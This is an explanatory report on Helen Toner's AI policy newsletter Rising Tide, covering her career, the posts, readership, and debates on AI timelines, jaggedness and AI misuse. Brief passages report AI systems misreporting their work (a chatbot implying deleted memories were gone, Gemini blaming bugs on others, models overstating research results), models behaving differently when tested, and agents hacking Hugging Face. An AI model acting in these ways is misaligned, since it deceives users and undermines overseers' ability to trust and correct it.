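# Rising Tide: Helen Toner's Newsletter on AI Policy and Safety

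## Who writes Rising Tide, what it has published and who reads it

*Rising Tide* is a newsletter about AI policy and safety that Helen Toner launched on the newsletter platform Substack on 1 April 2025. Toner runs a policy research center at Georgetown University in Washington and is a former board member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The newsletter has nine known posts, eight by Toner and one by a guest, and all but one came out in the first four months. Most of the posts discuss how soon and how unevenly AI will improve, what to do about people who would misuse it, and who should hold power over the most advanced systems.

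### Toner's career

Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, according to *Helen Toner*, her staff page at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She spent most of 2018 in Beijing, where she studied Chinese intensively and learned about China's AI sector as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. In 2019 she helped found CSET, which studies what AI and other new technologies mean for national security. She later became its director of strategy and foundational research grants, a job that included running a multimillion-dollar program of grants for technical research.

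While at CSET, Toner also sat on OpenAI's board. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

Toner became interim executive director of CSET on 2 September 2025, when Dewey Murdick stepped down, according to the center's announcement, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET still used the interim title on 22 April 2026, in a notice of Toner's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The center's staff page, which has entries up to August 2026, now lists Toner as Executive Director.

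### Aims and posts

In the About text for *Rising Tide*, Toner calls the newsletter an experiment. She planned to use it to "think in public", share more speculative ideas, and write about topics outside CSET's focus on national security, while continuing to publish "rigorous, objective, carefully reviewed" work with CSET. She presents the essays as her own thinking, not as work that CSET has reviewed.

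In practice the two overlap. The June 2025 post about a giant computing project in the United Arab Emirates is clearly about national security policy. A CSET workshop report that the news site Axios covered in January 2026 is about one of the questions in the 30 June 2025 post, how far AI can speed up AI research.

The newsletter opened with posts on 1, 3 and 5 April, and Toner said from the start that later ones would be more intermittent. The dates and counts below come from a copy of Toner's archive page for *Rising Tide* (2025) made after 21 July 2025. The last row is Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, which is missing from that copy and has no publication date.

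| Date | Post | Subject | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | "Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short | Even cautious forecasts now put human-level AI startlingly near | 121 | 19 |
| 3 April 2025 | The core challenge of AI alignment is "steerability" | Whether anyone can steer an AI system at all is a separate question from where to steer it | 56 | 10 |
| 5 April 2025 | Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse | Society should prepare for dangerous capabilities before they spread, instead of trying to lock them away | 78 | 14 |
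| 23 April 2025 | 2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026 | How good AI will get at tasks beyond math and coding | 98 | 15 |
| 12 May 2025 | In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI | How to keep creativity, risk-taking and competition while taking the dangers seriously | 57 | 20 |
| 6 June 2025 | Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually | Against the public case for Stargate UAE, the Emirati computing project | 186 | 18 |
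| 30 June 2025 | Unresolved debates about the future of AI | How far current methods can go, whether AI will improve AI, and whether it will remain a tool | 350 | 39 |
| 21 July 2025 | Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook | Guest essay by Miranda Bogen on chatbots that remember their users | 58 | 9 |
| Autumn 2025 | Taking Jaggedness Seriously | Why AI may stay very uneven across tasks, and what would follow | – | – |

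At least one of these posts, and probably two, began as a talk. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* is the transcript of a talk Toner gave in early October 2025 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. The 30 June post has the same title and three questions as her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), which the research nonprofit FAR.AI put online with a date of 30 May.

### The guest post on personalized AI

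Miranda Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, and used to work on AI policy at Meta. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen argues that chatbots that remember their users give AI companies the same motive social media companies had to gather intimate data and use it to hold attention, sell things and stop customers from leaving. The motive is strong because the models behind chatbots are fairly interchangeable, so a store of personal memories is one of the few things that ties a user to one company. Current safety testing would miss much of the harm because it mostly examines a model in isolation, while these risks come from the model combined with what it has accumulated about a person.

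Bogen gives the example of someone who uses one assistant to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and help with a budget. Nothing obvious then stops the same system from drawing on all of that information when it offers career advice or negotiates with a life insurer on the user's behalf.

Bogen's team tested the settings that let users erase what a chatbot remembers and found them unpredictable. Sometimes the memory was deleted, but at other times the chatbot suggested it was gone and further questioning showed that it still had the information. Bogen also quotes the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which tell it never to confirm to a user that it has changed or forgotten a memory.

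A reader commented that they had tried and failed to reproduce the deletion result with ChatGPT, and that it was missing from the longer brief on which the essay draws. The reader asked for the full transcript, which would show whether the chatbot recited the supposedly deleted fact, meaning it was still stored somewhere, or only said it was hiding something, which it may have made up. The Grok instruction is better evidence of a real problem, because a company has little reason to write such a line if deletion works reliably. The argument about incentives does not depend on either example.

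Toner's introduction to the piece adds two stories. In the first, Facebook used its data to identify moments when users felt worthless or vulnerable and sold that information to advertisers, who could then show beauty products to a teenage girl who had just deleted a selfie. In the second, chatbots were already driving some users to psychosis, divorce and suicide, in some cases "aided by rudimentary personalization features". Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Companion Piece*, quoted Bogen at length and broadly agreed about where personalization was heading, expecting it to go the way of social media "only more so". But Mowshowitz, whose own newsletter covers AI risk, ranked this far below other worries about AI and cautioned against reading such descriptions as sinister in themselves.

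### The slowdown

After Bogen's essay the posts nearly stopped. In a note above the jaggedness transcript, Toner wrote that the new role at CSET had cut into writing time, but still hoped to publish "at least a couple of posts" more before the end of 2025. In a *Fast Company* interview, which CSET excerpts in *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice in the AI safety debate*, Toner describes leading a staff of 50 across research, data, operations and external affairs.

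It is unclear whether any of the promised extras appeared. In May 2026 the newsletter directory Newsletterly listed *Rising Tide* as inactive, with its last post five months earlier, around December 2025. That post could be one of the extras, but it could just as well be the jaggedness transcript, if Toner published it some weeks after the conference. No post from 2026 has come to light as of early December.

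Toner has continued to comment on AI elsewhere in the meantime. CSET lists a TIME article on common misunderstandings about AI from December 2025, the Senate testimony in April, a Fortune op-ed about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models for download), and an interview with Australian television in August 2026 about AI models that act harmfully toward real people. The known Rising Tide essays all predate the events of 2026, so readers who want Toner's view of those events will have to look to sources like these.

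### Who reads it

The only public subscriber figure is "Over 6,000", which appears on a copy of the launch essay from 20 March 2026 preserved in Longterm Wiki's entry *Long Timelines to Advanced AI Have Changed My Mind*. Substack's figure includes both free subscribers and any paying ones, and it doesn't show how many open the emails or what jobs they have.

In her post on jaggedness, Toner guesses that the crowd at The Curve leans toward thinking AI might become very powerful quite soon. She thinks the newsletter's broader audience may lean the other way, expecting AI to stay uneven and perhaps assuming that progress will therefore be slow. If she is right, many subscribers are people she is trying to make more worried.

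Likes give a rough idea of how widely each post spread. *Unresolved debates* had 350 of the eight posts' 1,004 likes in the archive copy, and the post on the Emirates was a distant second. Older posts had longer to collect likes, so the 58 on Bogen's essay may mean only that it was new. The launch essay went from 121 likes in the archive copy to 161 by March 2026, so people were still finding it long after it came out. The essay on dynamism had almost the fewest likes but the second most comments, roughly one for every three likes, compared with one for every nine on *Unresolved debates*. Perhaps it started more arguments, though with numbers this small a couple of talkative readers could account for the gap.

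The number of likes an essay received is a poor guide to how much others discussed it. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* had only 78 likes, but interviewers repeatedly took it up. Nathan Labenz had Toner on The Cognitive Revolution as the writer of "a new substack", and the essay's central term, "adaptation buffers", appears in the episode's title, *Helen Toner: OpenAI Reflections, Adaptation Buffers, and AI in Warfare*. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours discussed Toner's case against nonproliferation and the sale of chips to the Emirates in a long interview recorded in September 2025. ChinaTalk, a show on China and technology policy, introduced Toner as someone "who substacks at Rising Tide" in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an episode that covered jaggedness.

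The launch essay, *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, has been reused the most widely. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published an audio version in a feed of its course readings. Readers also shared the essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion boards with long-running debates about advanced AI. LessWrong carried it under its original title. The Effective Altruism Forum post was titled *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, and a commenter there objected that forecasts had shortened mainly among people in tech. The research group Forethought called it a "great essay" in *Broad Timelines* and used its account of how the debate had shifted.

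Of these signs, the course reading is probably the strongest. Someone who teaches the subject judged the essay a good way to explain it to newcomers, and each new group of students may read it. A link post takes only a minute to make, and a catalog entry can take even less thought. Longterm Wiki, for example, lists the launch essay under a title that Toner did not give it, and rates its credibility two out of five because the site gives that score to Substack as a whole.

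Most of this reuse also comes from a fairly small community. The two forums, BlueDot, Forethought and 80,000 Hours all cater to people who already think advanced AI deserves serious attention, so popularity there is little evidence that the essays persuade anyone who doesn't. It is also hard to separate the newsletter's appeal from Toner's fame. The Effective Altruism Forum headline begins with the OpenAI board crisis, and The Cognitive Revolution opens with a reminder that the general public knows Toner best for the firing of Altman.

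The newsletter's influence on policy is even harder to trace. Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025, in the middle of the newsletter's busiest period, and made recommendations on security and transparency at the companies building the most advanced AI. But she had been testifying in Washington since 2019, so she might well have been invited without the newsletter.

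## How soon and how unevenly AI will improve

### Why "long" timelines are no longer long

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Toner used to work, published an 8,500-word post defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Toner begins the newsletter's first essay with that post because by 2025 a forecast of human-level AI in the 2030s counted as cautious. She says "human-level AI" instead of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because her term is openly vague, which makes people ask what the AI is human-level at and how anyone would measure it.

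Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start at once on safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because this work could also take 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years, and preferred to work on existing problems such as biased systems and surveillance. Toner thinks the debate was sensible. But the philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that many people who once held long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

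That weakens the case for waiting even if the skeptics are right. A skeptic who expects human-level AI in 15 years is giving the same estimate that people once used to argue for preparing. If the preparations take a decade, they have to begin within five years, and sooner if AI might arrive earlier than forecast. A skeptic who still wants to wait needs a different argument, such as that work done now will be useless by the time it matters. That argument has some merit because, as Ord points out, the leading companies, the core technology and the people in government may all have changed by 2035, so plans that fit today's conditions lose value. But that is a reason to choose durable work, such as building up a research field, and Ord thinks anyone who waits for certainty will have only blunt options left.

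The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who thought forecasts had shortened only in tech circles said someone had recently asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know current AI, but thought people in tech might not know how hard physics is. The comment is a fair correction to claims of consensus. According to surveys that Forethought cites, even AI researchers' forecasts ranged from years to centuries, despite shortening by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. The comment is less of a problem for Toner's argument, which needs only a decent chance of human-level AI within 20 years.

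Current forecasts remain far apart, partly because people are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
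| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over if its goals were wrong | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Patel's forecast is from the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Erdil's is from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month. Erdil earlier gave 2045 as the median date for automating all remote work, and now also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even the longest timeline in the table, full automation in 14 years, would have counted as short in 2016. Kokotajlo's probabilities, which Forethought breaks down by presidential term, add up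 to 76% by January 2037. Open Philanthropy once worked hard to defend a 10% probability for roughly the same date.

In an interview around the newsletter's launch, Toner said that very advanced AI was likely enough to deserve a lot of preparation. She did not say she expected superintelligence by about 2030, which is what "short timelines" now means.

### Whether anyone can steer it

Toner's second post, *The core challenge of AI alignment is "steerability"*, turns from when advanced AI will arrive to whether people can control it. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Toner separates whether a system is "steerable at all" from where to steer it, and calls the first the core challenge. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide alignment similarly, into a technical problem (making AI act on an intended set of values) and a normative one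 (choosing the values). They add that the normative problem has had relatively little attention, which is a reason to work on it too.

There is a good case for putting steerability first, since choosing values for a system has no effect if nobody can steer it. But a fully steerable system would serve whoever controls it, so solving the technical problem would make the choice of values more urgent.

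*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives probabilities for three ways steering AI might fail, first presented in early 2024. The highest is a 20 to 25% chance of a catastrophic problem from training that rewards AI for results on long, real-world tasks. Such training would extend the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, which is the subject of Toner's post of 23 April 2025.

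### Progress beyond mathematics and coding

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, start as ordinary language models trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers then give the model problems and let it write out a chain of thought. Training makes similar chains more likely if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that companies did so much of this with math and code because a computer can grade the answers. It can run the program or check the proof, so the number of attempts depends on computing power, not on how many human graders a company can pay.

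Automatic grading also helps after training, because a model can attempt a problem many times and submit the best answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark with 1,024 attempts at each problem, though OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them.

Being easy to check is different from having a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but someone has to run an experiment to find out. A poem written to fit a list of constraints has no single right version, but it is easy to check against the list.

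Toner asked how many other kinds of hard work computers can grade, and how far skill in the graded areas spills over into the rest. Companies were already using language models as judges, which works on any subject in principle, but with no guarantee that the verdicts match what people care about. Models trained on math and code had picked up some general habits, such as noticing a mistake and going back, but researchers could not predict how far this spillover would go. Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small share of what people want from AI, but she expected enough spillover that hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples would produce excellent performance in many other areas. She did not know whether one set of examples would cover "be a personal assistant" or whether booking a flight and scheduling a meeting would each need their own.

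The early evidence on spillover was disappointing. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reasoning models became much better at math, logic and coding during 2025 but still couldn't book a flight or organize an event. *A Bear Case*, a skeptical forecast from that year, had predicted that the training would not carry over meaningfully to areas where results are hard to check. It also expressed doubt that much longer chains of thought would lead to "math being solved", which now looks mistaken.

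The claim in Toner's April 2025 post that has held up best is that AI could go far beyond people in areas with automatic grading, as the program AlphaZero had done at Go by playing against itself. She named formal proof checkers as one kind of grader. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

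### How far the current approach can go

Toner's post *Unresolved debates about the future of AI* (30 June 2025) covers three disagreements. The first is whether today's methods will keep producing progress. Toner compares AI research to exploring a tree of possible technologies, and asks whether language models are on a good branch or researchers will have to go back and try another.

Optimists can point out that AI has come this far through small and medium-sized improvements, without a great breakthrough. Researchers also look for methods that improve with scale, rather than just making the same systems bigger. In 2025 several of these methods were still new, including reasoning training and training models to act as agents. Wider use also brings in data for the next model.

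However, models still made things up, failed unpredictably and didn't know when to say "I don't know". They could learn during training and use the text a user gave them, but they had no good way to learn a job over six months as an employee does. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thought this gap was a huge problem, and rated models "5/10" even at short language tasks such as tidying up a transcript. Patel has since moved to the forecast in the table above, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, would not have been surprised if models beat experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better.

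Toner uses one chart to show how the two camps talk past each other. METR, an independent AI evaluator, timed people on a set of tasks, then used those times to estimate the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. That length had been doubling about every seven months, and METR put it at about an hour for the best model of early 2025. A working month is around 167 hours, so at that rate models would reach month-long tasks after between seven and eight more doublings, or a little over four years. The optimists in Toner's account extend this trend to predict AI that can do a month's work by 2030.

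Skeptics focus on the 50% success rate in the same chart. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the errors, a model that gets each one right half the time will finish the job about 3% of the time. The tasks are also all software and reasoning problems, without the context that makes real work difficult.

Both readings are still plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This suggests that people who trusted the old trend were, if anything, too cautious. But the estimate is for well-specified tasks, and the skeptics' complaint was always about tasks that are not well specified.

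### How much AI can improve AI

METR thinks most of that speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, the subject of Toner's second debate. I. J. Good, a computer scientist who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. By May 2025 Toner could cite early, small examples of AI helping to build AI. Google had used its Gemini models in a system that sped up the training of a Gemini model by 1%. In informal conversations with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, junior AI researchers and engineers reported productivity gains of 10 to 150% from AI tools, and senior ones reported 2 to 30%. Claude had written about 80% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

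Toner also listed what could hold the process back. People had to check the AI's work for errors, and an AI that writes good code may still lack the judgment to decide which experiments are worth running. Some experiments also have to happen in the real world, which limits how fast they can go.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better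 without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each group measured something different. METR estimated how fast one company's models were improving, DeepMind described another company, and Epoch tested whether AI could come up with a single good research idea. AI can make a lab much faster by taking over the engineering, even if it is poor at inventing methods. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found this split within single projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Research judgment is the bottleneck on Toner's list that has held up best.

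It is harder to judge how reliable the METR estimate is. METR is an outside evaluator and saw internal data, which makes it a more credible source than a company describing itself, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning. DeepMind's position has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

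Good's explosion would require each gain to bring on the next, with the pace continuing to rise. Even if METR is right, a single doubling in the speed of progress is not enough to show this. It could be the start of an explosion or a one-time benefit from good coding tools.

### Whether AI will stay a tool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who describe AI as "normal technology", think of it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. Toner calls this a very reasonable starting point, since nearly all AI systems in 2025 worked that way. For example, someone opened ChatGPT, asked a question, got an answer and closed the app. If that continues, an AI system's own goals hardly matter, and policy can focus on who uses AI and for what.

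On the normal-technology view, fast technical progress also need not change the economy quickly. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* compares AI to electricity, which people use through appliances that someone first had to invent and others gradually adopted. It acknowledges that models are improving rapidly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan now call AI transformative but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace.

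Toner gives several reasons to doubt that AI will remain a tool. Unlike engineers, who assemble a phone from parts they understand, AI developers run an optimization process over data and can't explain the resulting system piece by piece. Some models had begun to notice when they were being tested, which undermines the test if they then behave differently. There is also a lot of money in systems that can pursue a broad goal without supervision. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes this last point further and argues that agents will beat pure tools in intelligence as well as in what they can do. An agreement to stick to tools would therefore be unstable, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

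As a middle position, Toner suggests thinking of advanced AI as something like a market or a bureaucracy. Neither has a mind, but both keep running when nobody is attending to them, and it makes sense to ask what they are optimizing for.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions in passing that OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. This is hard to fit with the picture of AI as an app that stops when the user closes it. Defenders of the tool view can reasonably answer that the agents were badly supervised tools and should be supervised better, but this assumes that companies will accept closer supervision of agents that are meant to need less of it.

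### Why AI may stay jagged

Jaggedness is the unevenness of AI ability across tasks that seem about equally hard to people. The term comes from a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick. In the October 2025 talk, Toner illustrates it with failures from 2024 and 2025. The best models of late 2024 could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. In 2025 Google's Gemini sold T-shirts online, then wrote a blog post reporting software bugs that were mostly its own failure to click in the right place. Claude, running a small shop at Anthropic, passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss.

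Those particular weaknesses may be gone by now. Toner's argument is about why new ones should keep appearing, and she offers four reasons.

- **Checking answers.** Companies can train a model hard on whatever a computer can grade. Nobody knows how to grade a business strategy that will take years to play out, or even a summer's worth of camp bookings for three children.
- **Context.** A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. Toner's colleague who manages grants at Georgetown has to know several clumsy web portals, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to call for an exception.
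- **Adversaries.** A scientist's AI assistant has no one trying to trick it. An AI system that deals with the public does, and one in military use faces an enemy with every reason to make it fail.
- **Physical work.** Even jobs that someone could do by video call may depend on hands-on experience. A senior scientist can advise on a lab experiment remotely, but is drawing on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment.

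Many people in AI expect the gaps to close. They imagine a "drop-in remote worker" that can take over any desk job without the employer changing anything, or they expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses. *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* offers some historical support for this view. AI could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and has written code on its own only since 2025, so weak spots can disappear quickly. But computers can check both arithmetic and code, so Toner's first reason would have predicted these gains too.

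Results from 2026 mostly support Toner's view. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that year but failed to match one recent advance in training methods. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. 80,000 Hours considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd, including vending machine simulators and a real cafe with an AI manager, so nobody can say with much confidence how fast it is changing.

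Toner does not claim that the gaps will last forever or that an uneven AI would be harmless. She accepts that AI may eventually beat people at everything, and compares the years before that to the mixing of hot and cold fluid. The mixture will end up at one temperature, but until then it swirls into intensely hot and cold patches, and the average temperature is a poor guide to conditions inside any of them.

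This makes the order in which abilities arrive very important for policy, because it determines who gains power, who loses out and who can respond. Toner expects organizations that can rebuild their work around AI to pull ahead of those waiting for an AI that can directly replace a worker. If people keep working alongside AI for a long time, governments and companies should also study how people come to trust AI advice and whether it changes their decisions. Such a period would also help "AI control", efforts to constrain and monitor systems that may not share human aims.

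After the talk, Toner added that if AI improves unevenly, people have to push now to use it for safety research and for defense against biological and cyber attacks, or these uses may lag behind others. Waiting for better models before putting much effort into them might make sense if AI were going to improve evenly. Safety research looks especially likely to lag because no program can reliably grade whether a new system is safe, while researchers who want a more capable model can often use a benchmark score as the grader.

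## Preparing society for AI misuse instead of blocking access

AI is gaining some skills, such as finding flaws in software or guiding laboratory work, that could help people who want to do enormous harm. Toner wrote about this danger on 5 April 2025, in the last of the newsletter's three launch essays. She doubts that governments can contain a dangerous ability for long, so she wants society to use the time before it spreads to strengthen its defenses.

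### The case for nonproliferation

The view Toner opposes has five steps:

1. AI is getting better, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to cause such harm, terrorist groups among them, that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop these attacks today, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.
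5. The only way to manage the risk is therefore strict nonproliferation, which means keeping the models that could help out of most people's hands.

She thinks the first four steps are basically right and the fifth is probably wrong. The first four establish that there is a serious danger, but not that anyone can block access or that nothing else would help.

Her main example of the fifth step is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want states to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" such as terrorists, and they base their proposals on how governments restrict weapons of mass destruction. Under compute security, governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs. Information security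 would protect a model's weights, the trained parameters that someone could copy and use to run the model. AI security, which Toner calls AI safeguards, covers technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack. The paper also has a plan for deterring rival countries from racing to superintelligence, but Toner's essay is not about that.

Toner can see a place for all three measures, but she objects to relying on them indefinitely, and especially for longer than a couple of years.

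### Why blocking access gets harder

The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once a developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching that level again drops quickly. Toner concludes that a policy's chance of success depends heavily on its aim.

A frontier target concerns whichever AI systems are the most advanced at the time. A government might want to know, for example, how close companies are to human-level AI. Very few developers can afford to build these systems, and they need huge computing clusters, so a government can find those developers. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. More people can reach that level every year, so a government has to watch more and more chips, downloads and people to enforce the same rule. Misuse is a fixed-capability target because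 a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the most advanced one.

Toner contrasts AI with nuclear weapons by imagining that bombs needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch the large stockpiles and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective. The uranium requirements for real bombs have not fallen like this, which is part of why nuclear nonproliferation has been possible.

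Researchers at Epoch AI found that the cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year over the previous three years, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, work that costs $100,000 today would cost about $8,000 in a year and $600 in two. Toner's chart shows the cost of training a model, but an attacker who downloads a model does not need to train it.

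*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a similar drop in the cost of hacking with AI. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 for each task that it and DeepSeek's V4-Pro could both solve every time. V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) released five months later, cost $0.28. Toner wrote that AI often moves from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in only a couple of years. An August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the time at a year or less.

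### Adaptation buffers

Supporters of open-source AI often conclude from this that nobody should try to limit access. Toner objects that this does nothing to reduce the danger. She proposes that society use an adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it is widely available.

For cybersecurity, she suggests telling operators of critical infrastructure what to expect and helping them rework their defenses. Governments could also reward companies for adding the newest AI capabilities to common security software before attackers get them, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more closely, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine. Many of these measures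 don't involve AI. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers them as a sketch, "not actually the right recommendations".

Toner expects that giving defenders a better model than attackers have will work in some cases. For example, a GPT-6 could protect against attacks made with a GPT-5. Some people think this is enough, but she sees it as only one part of the effort. People still have to build the tools, persuade others to use them, and install patches in places like hospitals and water plants.

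Companies can delay the end of a buffer by keeping new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, and Toner favors this "precautionary friction". Researchers can make the buffer start earlier by forecasting specific dangers. AI companies had begun running trials to measure how much their models helped people with the work of making a biological weapon, and in early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

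Toner accepts some nonproliferation temporarily, to let defenders prepare. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want much the same thing. When she presses them, they are often at least as worried about AI taking over as about terrorists, and expect AI to progress so fast that the restrictions would be brief anyway. They talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Toner thinks this backfires, because listeners hear a call for permanent and invasive controls.

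Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had already proposed the general idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm from a given level of spread by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Their examples include losing control to AI decision-makers, a risk for which Toner has much less faith in adaptation. Toner's main addition is a limited period for adapting, the buffer, so one can ask whether a particular defense will be ready before it ends.

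Ten days after Toner's essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also prefers resilience to nonproliferation. They warn that drastic government intervention would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure. They expect change to be slow enough that society has plenty of time to adapt, while Toner supports a similar policy but takes seriously the possibility that there will be very little time.

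### How long a buffer lasts

Epoch AI measured one part of the buffer for hacking on 16 October 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In a later edition of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and a little below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April (165). They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

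The six-to-seven-month figure counts back from October, but people had been able to download GLM-5.3 since about the end of August. The time between releases is more useful for defenders. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and an open model with nearly the same score came out a little under five months later. AISI also compares release dates, and found that the leading open models of the first half of 2026 lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag in general ability may be even shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December.

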